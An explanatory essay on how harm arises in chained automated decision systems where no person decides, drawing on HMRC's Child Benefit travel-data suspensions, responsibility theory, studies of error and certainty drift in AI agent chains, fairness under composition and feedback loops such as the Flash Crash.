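# Harm from chains of automated systems in which nobody makes the decision

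## What a chained automated system is, and what it means that nobody decided

A chained automated system handles a case in several automated steps, each using the output of the one before. Tax offices, benefit agencies, banks and insurers use such systems to check claims, set prices and stop payments. Sometimes a person loses money or a service they had a right to, although no official or employee chose that result for them or reviewed it before it took effect. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have asked how such harm arises and who should answer for it.

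Many of the well-documented cases come from government systems that run on fixed rules, such as Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients. These systems are automated but are not AI in the modern sense. Newer chains contain language models that plan their own steps, a difference important enough to need separate treatment.

### A chain of four components

A component is one automated part of a system that takes an input and produces an output. A chain is several components connected so that the output of one becomes the input of the next, and a handoff is the point at which that happens. Take an invented benefit agency that wants to stop paying people who have moved abroad. Nothing in its chain needs AI:

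1. A data match compares the list of claimants with airline records. It flags each claimant who has a flight out and no flight back within twelve weeks.
2. A risk score turns the flag and a few other facts, such as a recent change of bank account, into a number from 0 to 100.
3. A threshold rule compares that number with 70. At 70 or above, it produces an instruction to suspend.
4. An automatic letter program stops the next payment and prints a letter asking the claimant to prove that she still lives in the country.

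A claimant who flies out on holiday and comes home by ferry gets the flag, scores 74 and loses her payment. There are three handoffs between the airline's record and her bank account.

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, did something similar to this example with Child Benefit, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The Home Office matched claimants against airline data, and HMRC suspended payments and sent letters asking for evidence of residence. It did this to 23,794 claimants in the first rollout and later confirmed that 59% of them were eligible. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the land border appeared in the data to have emigrated. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that the same happened to a family who never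 boarded their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The parallel isn't exact, because the auditors describe no risk score and HMRC told them that its staff, following guidance, made each suspension by hand.

It is hard to identify which component makes the decision. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a committee chapter, lists five things that automation can do in an administrative decision: make it, make an interim assessment, recommend a decision, guide a human through the facts and law, or automate part of the fact-finding. In the invented agency, the data match finds facts, the score is an interim assessment, and the threshold rule looks most like the decision, although the score has already determined the outcome if nearly everyone with a high score loses the payment. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued before the European Union's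 Court of Justice that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The National Law Review reported that the court disagreed, holding that a score counts as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

### Why organisations build them

There is a good case for using these chains, starting with the number of people involved. HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and may hear nothing from a claimant between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. It estimated overpayments from fraud and error at £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of spending. It considered asking every claimant to reconfirm eligibility from time to time instead, which would give millions of people paperwork to find the few who are ineligible. Based on its pilot, HMRC estimated that the travel match would return £14 for every £1 spent. The Cabinet Office and the Treasury usually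 expect at least £3.

Automation can also make decisions fairer, a point its critics sometimes pass over. In Brookings' *Why AI is just automation*, the computer scientist Josh Kroll considers a bank that replaces a banker's judgment with a credit score and a cutoff. The banker could make an exception for a promising applicant who failed the formal criteria, but Kroll observes that in practice such flexibility often favours well-connected existing customers. A cutoff makes no exceptions for connections. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) contrasts human susceptibility to fatigue, emotion and self-interest with machines that do exactly as instructed. The paper offers this as a premise and does not measure it, though everyday experience makes it plausible.

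When a system does exactly as instructed, a wrong instruction affects everyone it fits. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), guidance from the office that drafts Australian federal bills, lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks. In the British case, enquiries rose quickly even though staff carried out the suspensions. HMRC opened 268 new enquiries in the week of 8 September 2025 and 5,240 in the week of 20 October, some days after it had realised that something was wrong.

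### Three things "nobody decided" can mean

Someone who complains that nobody decided may mean that nobody chose this outcome for this person, that nobody saw it before it took effect, or that nobody can be identified afterwards as having brought it about. These are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but with small changes to the invented agency, one can be true without the others.

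Suppose that each evening a clerk reads a list of the next day's suspensions but has no power to remove a name. The clerk would know in advance that the ferry passenger's payment was going to be suspended, and the agency's files show who set the threshold at 70, but nobody decided that she in particular should lose her payment.

Suppose an investigator suspects this claimant and enters a signed order to suspend her payment if no return flight appears within a month. She comes home by ferry, and when the month ends, the chain stops her payment overnight. The investigator chose this outcome for her, but nobody looked at her current circumstances when the payment stopped.

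Or a caseworker opens her file, concludes that she has emigrated, overrides a score of 40 and watches the suspension go through. A person chose this outcome and saw it, but the whole office shares the login and the caseworker leaves no note, so a year later nobody can establish who it was.

The distinction matters when deciding how to fix the system. The clerk's list lets the agency see what is happening but gives it no way to act on it. Better records would help the ferry passenger find out whom to blame, but they would not have kept her payment going.

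Whether anyone made a decision has also mattered in a court case that did not involve AI. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest, and he had asked the office to waive the interest. An officer entered some details into a template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, was an offer to accept A$839,115.43 in full settlement. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid. The tax office later maintained that it had never agreed to waive anything.

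In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion, and that the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought it would undermine administrative law if an agency could disown a letter it had sent as a decision because the letter didn't match the officer's thoughts. He also doubted the majority's view that such situations would be rare, because so much decision-making was moving to machines. Nobody at the office had read the letter or chosen to waive the interest, but the court knew which officer had typed in the details. The office, whose template it was, benefited from the finding that nobody had decided.

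### The choices that remain

Even a chain that runs without human intervention reflects many human choices. Somebody bought or commissioned the components. Somebody connected them, and in doing so judged that airline data was good enough evidence of where a person lives. People also picked 70 over 80, chose to stop payments before asking questions, and decided how many people would answer claimants' phone complaints.

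HMRC's rollout shows how ordinary such choices can look when people make them. In the pilot, experienced staff checked payroll tax records for signs of a UK job before opening an enquiry, which removed 12% of the matches. Those staff were not available in time for the rollout, and HMRC judged the check too complicated for their temporary replacements, so a workshop of operations staff, analysts and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process. This addressed a staffing problem but increased the chance that people working in Britain would lose their payments. The National Audit Office reports that the project had no single senior owner and that nobody formally assessed the risk of the change.

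Choosing a rule differs from deciding a case. Someone who sets a threshold can know that some of the people above it will be innocent, but not which ones, while someone who decides a case can ask whether the rule makes sense for that claimant. HMRC had made the first kind of judgment before its rollout. It expected to catch some eligible claimants, fewer than 1% of all recipients, and assessed the harm to them as a "small additional administrational burden". Nobody chose to suspend the family at the departure gate, but "nobody decided" is misleading, mainly because it obscures HMRC's choice of a process that it knew would suspend some families like them.

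Kroll calls "the computer decided" a fallacy, because people determine what automation decides. One of his examples is the formula Stanford's hospital system used to allocate scarce COVID-19 vaccines. It gave much more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of infection. The first group included only five of 1,300 residents (junior doctors, many of them treating patients) but hundreds of senior staff who were working from home. After complaints, a review added two more residents. Somebody had chosen the weights, though presumably without intending to leave the residents unprotected.

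Some questions cannot be reduced to rules. Examples in drafting guidance from OPC (2025) include whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts. According to the guidance, Australian Senate committees look for provisions under which a system would apply preset criteria inflexibly to matters that call for a judgment on the merits of each case. However, a 2026 bill to reform Australia's disability insurance scheme would let computer systems make evaluative decisions, as reported in iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

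### Responsibility and many hands

"Who is responsible?" also combines several questions. Causal responsibility is having contributed to an outcome, and the airline that supplied the ferry passenger's record has some of it. Moral responsibility is being open to blame or praise. Dennis Thompson's *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) sets out the usual account, on which a person is responsible insofar as their act or omission was a cause of the outcome and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Legal liability is a duty in law to compensate someone or bear a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing blameworthy. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences for it. The head of the invented agency may be accountable to a parliamentary committee for suspensions that she neither ordered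 nor could have foreseen.

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson named this difficulty in large organisations the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to keep looking for particular people by asking what each caused and what each willed.

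Thompson's later article makes two useful suggestions for finding who is responsible. The first is to describe the outcome more narrowly. Even if it is impossible to name the person who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, it may be possible to name those who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. The second is to be stricter about ignorance as an excuse. An executive can be at fault without having foreseen exactly what a particular subordinate would do, because some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them. For the ferry passenger, this means asking who connected a record of flights to a rule about residence, and whether they should have expected people to travel by sea. Thompson concedes that the harm may still be larger than the sum of what individuals did wrong. Philosophers who write about machines call a similar remainder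 the responsibility gap. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that philosophers reach such conclusions too quickly, and that the conclusions owe more to philosophers' methods than to the cases.

Automation makes the problem worse in at least two ways. The first is timing. In the kind of office Thompson had in mind, a file passed through people who could, at least in principle, stop and object. In an automated chain, most of the people involved have finished their work before the case exists. The engineer who set up the match has moved to another job by the time the ferry passenger books her holiday, and the components running that night have little capacity to recognise an error, as Kroll says of machines generally.

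The other difficulty is that the people involved often work for different organisations, each still running its own part. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, start from Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 argument that groups build computer systems and may include parts that other people wrote. In her day a vendor might combine such parts into one finished product. Now, they argue, a provider (the organisation that supplies a system) often keeps running its component as a service, and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system on people) connects to it over a network without controlling it. A version of this happened between two government departments, HMRC and the Home Office. The Home Office match covered absences over the previous twelve months in the pilot, but five years in the rollout. HMRC had not planned the change and noticed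 it only after the rollout had begun, because the rate of matches looked much the same as before.

### Chains of AI agents

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to what it receives. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a database search or a payment system, to carry out a task in several steps without a person approving each step. The invented agency could rebuild its chain with four AI agents. One would search the travel records and summarize them, another would assess the summary, a third would apply the agency's policy, and a fourth would write to the claimant and stop the payment.

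In a chain of fixed rules, each component passes on a flag or a number in a format that somebody specified. Agents usually pass each other ordinary prose, which can include doubts, guesses or instructions. The route can also vary, because an agent may search a second database or send the case to a different agent after finding something. Agents therefore do some of the work of connecting components while a case is running, whereas in the older chain a person did it once, beforehand.

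That has advantages. Caetano and colleagues complain that automated systems lack common sense when objectives are unclear, and a language model that finds a ferry ticket in the file may well take it into account, which the threshold rule never could. But some of the consistency that made automation attractive is lost. Kroll holds that even a complicated machine-learning system is a rule, a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. This is true of language models only in a limited sense, because operators commonly run them with some randomness, so two identical files can end differently, and nobody can work out the rule in advance by inspecting the model.

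This changes what it means that nobody chose the outcome. When the fixed chain suspended the ferry passenger's payments, an official had at least chosen the threshold of 70, and a critic could ask that official to defend it. The manager of the agents may have written only that they should suspend payment where there is serious doubt about residence. The model then worked out that night what counted as serious doubt in her case, and a person may never have set any threshold.

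## How an error changes form as it passes from one component to the next

A component usually uses more information to produce a flag or score than the flag or score contains. The next component doesn't receive the rest unless somebody arranged to keep it, so a guess can look like a fact by the end of the chain.

### A probability becomes a reason

Suppose the invented benefit agency pays 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are cheating. Its data match catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000. That makes 900 correct flags and 4,950 wrong ones, so 900 of the 5,850 flagged people, about 15%, are cheating.

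Honest claimants outnumber dishonest ones 99 to 1, so a component that wrongly flags only 5% of honest claimants still produces mostly wrong flags. Many people expect a much higher share of the flags to be correct, because a 5% error rate sounds as if the component should be right about 95% of the time.

The flag still raises the chance that a given claimant is cheating from 1% to 15%. That is a good reason to ask her a question but a poor reason to stop her payment, because an agency that stopped payment to everyone flagged would cut off more than five honest people for every cheat. The next component, however, receives only the word "flagged", which could be used to justify either action.

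The data match that flags the ferry passenger supports a statement about a group, that 15% of the people it flags are cheating. The flag is a yes or no about her. Overnight a program copies it into her file as a Y and a date in a field named "residence query". The risk score adds points for the Y, the threshold rule produces an instruction to suspend, and the letter program picks the sentence that goes with that instruction: "Our records indicate that you no longer live in the country." Nobody has learned anything more about her since the match ran, but a 15% chance that she is cheating has turned into a finding that she has left the country. A caseworker who opens the file a month later could easily mistake that finding for the result of an enquiry.

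The 15% also depends on how many people in this population are cheating. If the agency ran the same match on 100,000 people of whom 10,000 were cheating, 9,000 of its 13,500 flags would be correct, or two thirds. The component would have the same error rates and pass on the same word. Staff who had learned how far to trust flags in one group would misjudge flags in the other.

### Doubt, origin and purpose

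*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how doubt is lost when one component passes its output to the next. The paper is about AI agents, but the mechanism applies equally to a chain of fixed rules. A component can produce the same output whether it has overwhelming evidence or almost no basis for preferring one answer to another. In the benefit agency, scores of 70 and 99 both produce the instruction to suspend. The paper adds that a completed field or a valid instruction looks as though somebody has checked it, even though it shows only that the format is right.

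Passing on the score as well helps, but *LProp* (2026), a paper on AI agents, points out that a score leaves out the alternative explanations. A 15% chance of cheating doesn't show that the most likely innocent explanation is a missing return journey. Somebody given only the number could be more cautious but wouldn't know to look for a ferry booking. However, passing on a full description gives every later step more to process.

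Handoffs also lose provenance, the record of where data came from and what anyone has done to it since. Suppose the agency adds a second match with the same error rates, and both matches flag the same claimant. The next component receives two flags but no record of whether the second match used independent evidence. If it did, the chance that she is cheating rises to about 77%, but if it ran on a copy of the same airline data and flagged the same people, the chance stays at 15%.

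Antena 3's *Marea Britanie începe să retragă drepturile de rezidență post-Brexit ale cetățenilor UE*, a Romanian article relaying the Guardian, describes a letter to the Home Office from the3million, a group that campaigns for EU citizens in Britain. The group wrote that the travel data included flights that people had booked but not taken. One person's record showed two outbound flights with no return between them. Anyone reading that record could see that something was wrong, but a component that received only a total number of days abroad could not detect the error. This is a campaign group's account of one case, though it fits what happened to the family at the departure gate.

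The article is mainly about a new use of travel data, to help decide which EU citizens have been away too long to keep their provisional residence rights. Such reuse can go wrong even when the data are accurate, because an output good enough for one purpose may not be good enough for another. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between using a signal for diagnosis, to rank or pick out cases, and using it for control, where it directly determines what happens next. A signal is good enough for diagnosis if it puts the likelier cases near the top, but control needs a threshold that reliably means the same thing each time.

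Their survey covers systems built on language models, but HMRC's travel match, which was ordinary data matching, shows the same shift. According to the National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, HMRC saw an opportunity in 2021 to find people it might investigate. In the 2025 rollout, HMRC suspended payments on the basis of a match and asked questions afterwards. When it relaunched the scheme in March 2026, it went back to asking first, giving claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it stopped any payment.

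### When the handoff is prose

AI agents could in principle do better, because they can express doubt in prose. One agent can tell another that a claimant may have left the country but that her return journey could be missing from the data. That doubt is lost, however, if the next agent drops the "may" when it summarizes or rewrites the sentence.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make claims sound more certain when they rewrite them. Five models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. One radiology sentence gave a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and the rewrite gave it as the cause. When the models repeatedly paraphrased their own output, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology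 sentences sound more certain after one pass and 40% after five. With the scientific sentences, the change came mostly on the first pass and then levelled off.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The human volunteers who checked the judging agreed only weakly with one another about which text was more certain, although the judging model came closer to their consensus than the average volunteer did. Llama 3.3 weakened claims in the radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them. When the models worked on the full findings section of a radiology report, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of its statements. A chain that passes whole documents might therefore keep more of the original doubt than one that passes single sentences.

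Telling models to be accurate reduces these changes somewhat. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) revisits an experiment in which 15 agents passed a message down a line, each told to be as accurate as possible. Without that instruction, the message drifted from its original meaning faster. Belem and colleagues found that telling models to preserve meaning, avoid inventing content and preserve certainty cut the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. Models then strengthened claims about as rarely as they weakened them, but still got many individual sentences wrong.

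*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mostly studied chains of translations, found that distortion grew with longer chains. It also found that operators could limit the distortion by controlling the temperature, a setting for how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. But Belem and colleagues found that setting the temperature to zero made models change the level of certainty more often, usually by increasing it. An operator who lowers the temperature to keep the content stable may therefore lose more of the doubt expressed in the original text.

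Other researchers propose sending the doubt separately from the prose. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) describes a maths problem in which one agent makes a misinterpretation that later agents accept. Each later agent looks reliable when judged only on its own step, but a measure of uncertainty carried along the chain marks the final answer as doubtful. Shi and colleagues propose attaching part of a model's internal state to its output. They had Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answer each question 20 times using web search, and counted it as uncertain when the answers differed widely in meaning. The internal state identified those cases better than the answer alone, a numerical score or a written explanation did. The test measured how well doubt could be recovered, but not whether the next agent would act more sensibly on it. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial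 models often don't have.

### Four agents and 346 planted errors

An outright mistake can change form in the same way. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) followed a large number of mistakes through a chain of AI agents that wrote financial reports, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst agent calculated growth rates and ratios, a writer agent turned these into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer agent checked it. After the researcher, each agent saw only the text from the agent before it. The reviewer could therefore check the report for internal consistency but not against the filings.

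Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher's output across 140 questions, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then checked every stage for these errors. GPT-4o acted as an auditor without access to the right answers, and a simple program compared numbers with reference figures.

| Text examined | Form of the information | Found by GPT-4o | Found by number matching |
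|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | figures copied from filings | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's | growth rates and ratios | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's | narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's | approved report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest fall came when figures turned into calculations. The paper illustrates this with Boeing's cost of goods sold, misreported as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst derives an 8.3% rise from it, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the analysis, calling it well structured. A reader could have checked the original figure against one line in a filing, but would now have to work back through the explanation and the calculation to find it.

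Part of the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% may be because agents sometimes leave out a figure, and a detector can't find an error that is no longer there. The percentages are shares of all 346 planted errors, so missing errors count as undetected. The paper doesn't separate these from errors that were still in the text but that the detector missed. In a later test with another model and no checking, 39.3% of the planted figures were missing from the final text.

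That later test compared ways of checking for errors in a chain built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The final report retained 60.7% of the planted figures with no check, 58.4% with a check at the end, and 16.2% with a check at every handoff, which the paper calls a gate. The share of reports free of planted errors was 20.0% with the end check and 68.6% with gates.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens at all. The 16.2% is a strong result for checking at handoffs, but the comparison with the end check is not entirely fair, because the end check was designed to detect errors without correcting them, while the gates sent corrections to the next agent. An end check that returned the report for revision might have done much better. The gates also had reference figures to compare with, which a real agency would have to obtain from its source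 documents.

However, reports were rated less internally consistent with gates than with the end check, at 3.93 compared with 4.44 on a scale of 1 to 5. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the wrong figure was removed but never replaced with the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar reasonably reply that a smooth report gets a higher rating even when its numbers are false.

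The models in both tests are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may catch more. A larger and newer model, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0% of the errors in the researcher's text, but its result for the finished report is only a projection. All the planted errors were large errors in financial figures, so the same rates may not hold for smaller errors or for a statement such as "she appears to have emigrated".

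### Why the escape rates do not multiply

Singh and Pawar also give a formula for how many errors will survive. The three gates missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of errors respectively, and multiplying these escape rates gives

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%.

The paper compares its formula's prediction with the measured 16.2% and attributes the gap to gates missing numbers that the agents had rounded or reformatted. But the formula predicts the share of errors that pass every gate, while the 16.2% counts figures still present in the final text, and an agent may drop a figure that no gate caught. The paper reports that the gates together caught 76.9%, so 23.1% passed them all, more than twice the prediction.

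The second gate's 48.3% escape rate appears to cover all 346 errors, not just those that had escaped the first gate, so multiplying the gates' rates assumes that they miss errors independently. The first gate caught about 261 errors and missed 85. If the gates were independent, the other two should have stopped about 48 of those 85, but they stopped about five. Nearly every error they caught was one that the first gate had already caught and the agents had failed to remove. The gates used the same method, so a number written in a form that gets past one of them will probably get past the others. Estimates of a whole chain's reliability often assume independence too.

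The later gates may have been useful despite the overlap. Singh and Pawar advise putting resources into the first gate, but 70.2% of the planted figures were still in the analyst's text after it. After the second gate, 24.6% were left in the writer's text, compared with 65.9% at that stage in the chain with no checks. Repeating a correction that an agent had ignored may account for much of this difference. Testing that would require running a chain with the first gate alone, which Singh and Pawar did not do.

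### When later agents correct errors

Other chains of agents have reduced errors without any gates. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into claims, scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how poorly the evidence supported it, and averaged the scores. Their "amplification factor" is the last agent's average divided by the first agent's. A factor above 1 means errors grew along the chain, and a factor below 1 means they shrank, which the paper calls attenuation.

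In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.645. The factor for two agents was 0.837. Of the individual claims tracked from one agent to the next, 35.2% were classified as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as errors that persisted and 7.3% as errors that got worse. Corrections were more common between the second and third agents than between the first and second. Another 11.4% of claims disappeared, which can lower the score without making the answer more accurate. Factual accuracy fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769.

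The paper doesn't discuss the possibility that the improvement in its main result only means that Llama 3 70B makes fewer unsupported claims in any position. GPT-5.3 seems always to have gone first in these chains and Llama always third, judging by their average scores, which exactly match those for the first and third positions. A smaller comparison tested six different orders. When GPT-5.3 went last, it scored 0.326 and 0.338, against an average of 0.418 when it went first, so having earlier answers to work from does appear to help. The best results still came from chains that ended with Llama.

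The difference from Singh and Pawar's chain probably comes from the information available to the later agents. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question and all the earlier answers, on topics that appear often in any language model's training data. An agent that reads a false claim about photosynthesis can correct it from general knowledge. A false figure for Boeing's costs in a particular year is harder to recognise, and a false claim about the ferry passenger's whereabouts is harder still. An agent that receives a summary saying she has emigrated could correct it only by checking another source, such as her file or a ferry booking.

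Jamshidi and colleagues also announced tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but they report no separate results for them. Those results would have made the two studies easier to compare.

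## How components that each work as specified produce harm together

In Singh and Pawar's experiment, the chain started with wrong figures. A chain can also harm people when every component works as specified. Specifications usually allow a small share of errors, and the errors of many components add up. A specification also describes how one component responds to its own input, but the effect on a person may depend on how several components respond to one another.

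### Ten steps and three checks

Suppose a chain has ten steps, each of which handles 99% of cases correctly. A case comes out right only if all ten steps get it right. If the steps fail independently, the chance of that is

0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, or about 90%.

In an agency with 100,000 claimants, a chain of ten steps would give about 9,600 people a wrong result, even though the supplier of each step could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. If each step were right 95% of the time, the whole chain would be right in only about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰ = 0.599).

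The calculation assumes that no later step corrects an earlier mistake and that the steps fail on unrelated cases. If each of the ten steps fails on a different 1% of people, the chain is right 90% of the time. If all ten fail on the same 1%, such as those who travel by ferry, the chain is right 99% of the time, but those people bear all of the errors.

Safeguards let more errors through, on average, when they fail on the same cases. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of errors. If their failures are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of errors. If they miss the same errors, as Singh and Pawar's gates largely did, 10% get through, a hundred times as many.

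Real checks are likely to fall somewhere in between. Suppose that each of the three checks misses 10% of errors. None of them can detect 5% of all errors, because they rely on the same airline data, and they miss the remaining errors independently. Two checks together then miss 5.3% of errors, and three miss 5.01%. Adding more checks of the same kind could never bring the figure below 5%. Testing each check alone would not reveal this, because each would miss 10% whether or not the others missed the same errors. The agency would have to record which errors each check misses and compare the lists.

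### Fair components and an unfair whole

Fairness can also disappear when components are combined. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mostly use a definition called individual fairness. For each task, some measure D says how different two people are in the respects that matter for that task, on a scale from 0 to 1. A component is fair if their chances of a favourable result differ by no more than that:

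|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v).

Two people who are equally qualified for a job must therefore have the same chance of seeing an advertisement for it.

Their main example is a web page where an employer and a seller of household goods compete for a single advertising space. The seller pays more, so it wins whenever both bid. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, but Ana has just had a baby and is much more likely to buy household goods.

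| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the employer bids | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the seller bids | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of seeing the job advertisement | 0.5 × 80% = 40% | 0.9 × 80% = 72% |

The employer treats Ana and Ben identically. The seller treats them differently, but only because they differ as customers, which its own measure allows. Ben is still almost twice as likely to hear about the job. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, for practically any two tasks and any way of settling ties, there are fair components that combine unfairly like this. Their theorem doesn't imply that every pair of fair components does.

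Dwork and Ilvento also propose a remedy in which one advertiser is picked at random before either considers the person, and only that advertiser can bid. With a coin toss, Ana and Ben each see the job advertisement 40% of the time. The result is fair, but Ben is worse off and Ana is no better off, and the page stays empty more often. They acknowledge that showing fewer advertisements is the remedy's main drawback.

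An employer that tries to fix the problem alone can make it harder to see. If it notices that too few women see its advertisement and bids more for women in general, it will win more often for women without children, whom the seller values less, but the seller will still outbid it for new mothers. The employer's figures for men and women may then look equal while new mothers remain excluded. The employer may have no data on who is a parent, and the law may forbid it to collect any.

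Group averages can also mislead when a system applies the same kind of component twice. In one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, two groups each have an average acceptance rate of 75%. Everyone in the first group has a 75% chance, while half of the second group have a 50% chance and the other half are certain to be accepted. After two applications, 93.75% of the first group are accepted at least once, but only 87.5% of the second. Dwork and Ilvento treat this gap as partly a technicality, because individuals' chances have moved closer together.

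Suppose a benefit agency suspends claimants only when two independent data matches both flag them. In one region, each match has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging any honest claimant. In another, half the honest claimants never travel and are never flagged, while each match has a 20% chance of wrongly flagging any of the others. Each match wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in both regions, but the agency wrongly suspends 1% of them in the first region and 2% in the second. An auditor who tested the matches separately would find no difference between the regions.

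Dwork and Ilvento conclude that tests of single components cannot establish that a system is fair. Such tests also cannot establish that it is unfair, because a designer can sometimes build a fair system from components that look unfair alone.

### A loop between two pricing rules

In an advertising auction, the components compete once and then the page loads. When one component's output returns to it through another, a small effect can grow with each round. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, while used copies started at $35.54. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a researcher in his laboratory found the listings and how Eisen worked out the pricing rules. Both sellers appeared to be using simple formulas,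 not AI.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268, an increase of about 27%.

When Eisen's laboratory first saw the listings, the cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91 and the more expensive one about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds at this rate would raise the higher price almost exactly to the peak of $23,698,655.93 that Eisen recorded on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. If the loop had started from prices like these, it would have needed about 41 daily rounds to reach $2.2 million, so it may have run for roughly six weeks before anybody outside noticed.

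Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a small amount. Eisen guesses that bordeebook, which had a much longer record of good reviews, didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a markup. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either rule would have set a stable price at once. Prices grew because the product of the two factors was greater than 1. If bordeebook had charged a premium of 0.1% instead of 27%, prices would have drifted slowly down.

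Eisen reports no sale at these prices, so the case shows how a loop works more than how it harms anyone. A maximum price in either formula would have stopped the growth.

### The Flash Crash

The same kind of feedback caused real losses when it ran faster and in a market where people had to trade. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), a report by staff of the two US market regulators, covers an afternoon when share indices already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. The programs involved followed trading rules and were not AI agents.

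The trouble began in the market for E-Mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) identifies as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth more than $4 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". Sellers normally tie sales to volume to avoid flooding a market, because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using manual trades together with programs that accounted for price and time, but this program finished in 19 minutes.

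That afternoon, trading volume was a poor guide to how many buyers there were. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, largely to one another, because they rarely hold much for long. This added to the volume, so the 9% rule allowed the seller's program to sell faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that at one stage these firms traded about 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Under the rule, that volume would allow the program to sell another 2,430 contracts, about twelve times as many as the firms had absorbed.

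Just before 2:45:28, the E-Mini price fell 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts, according to Duffy's (2010) Senate testimony for CME Group, which runs the market. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. The market reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 in the next three minutes.

The selling program kept going until 2:51. It sold about 35,000 contracts while prices were falling before the pause, and some 40,000 while they were recovering afterward. Its rule was the same in both periods, and the difference was that buyers had returned. One event can't prove that the five-second pause brought them back, but the pause gave buyers time to place orders and interrupted the exchange of contracts among the fast traders.

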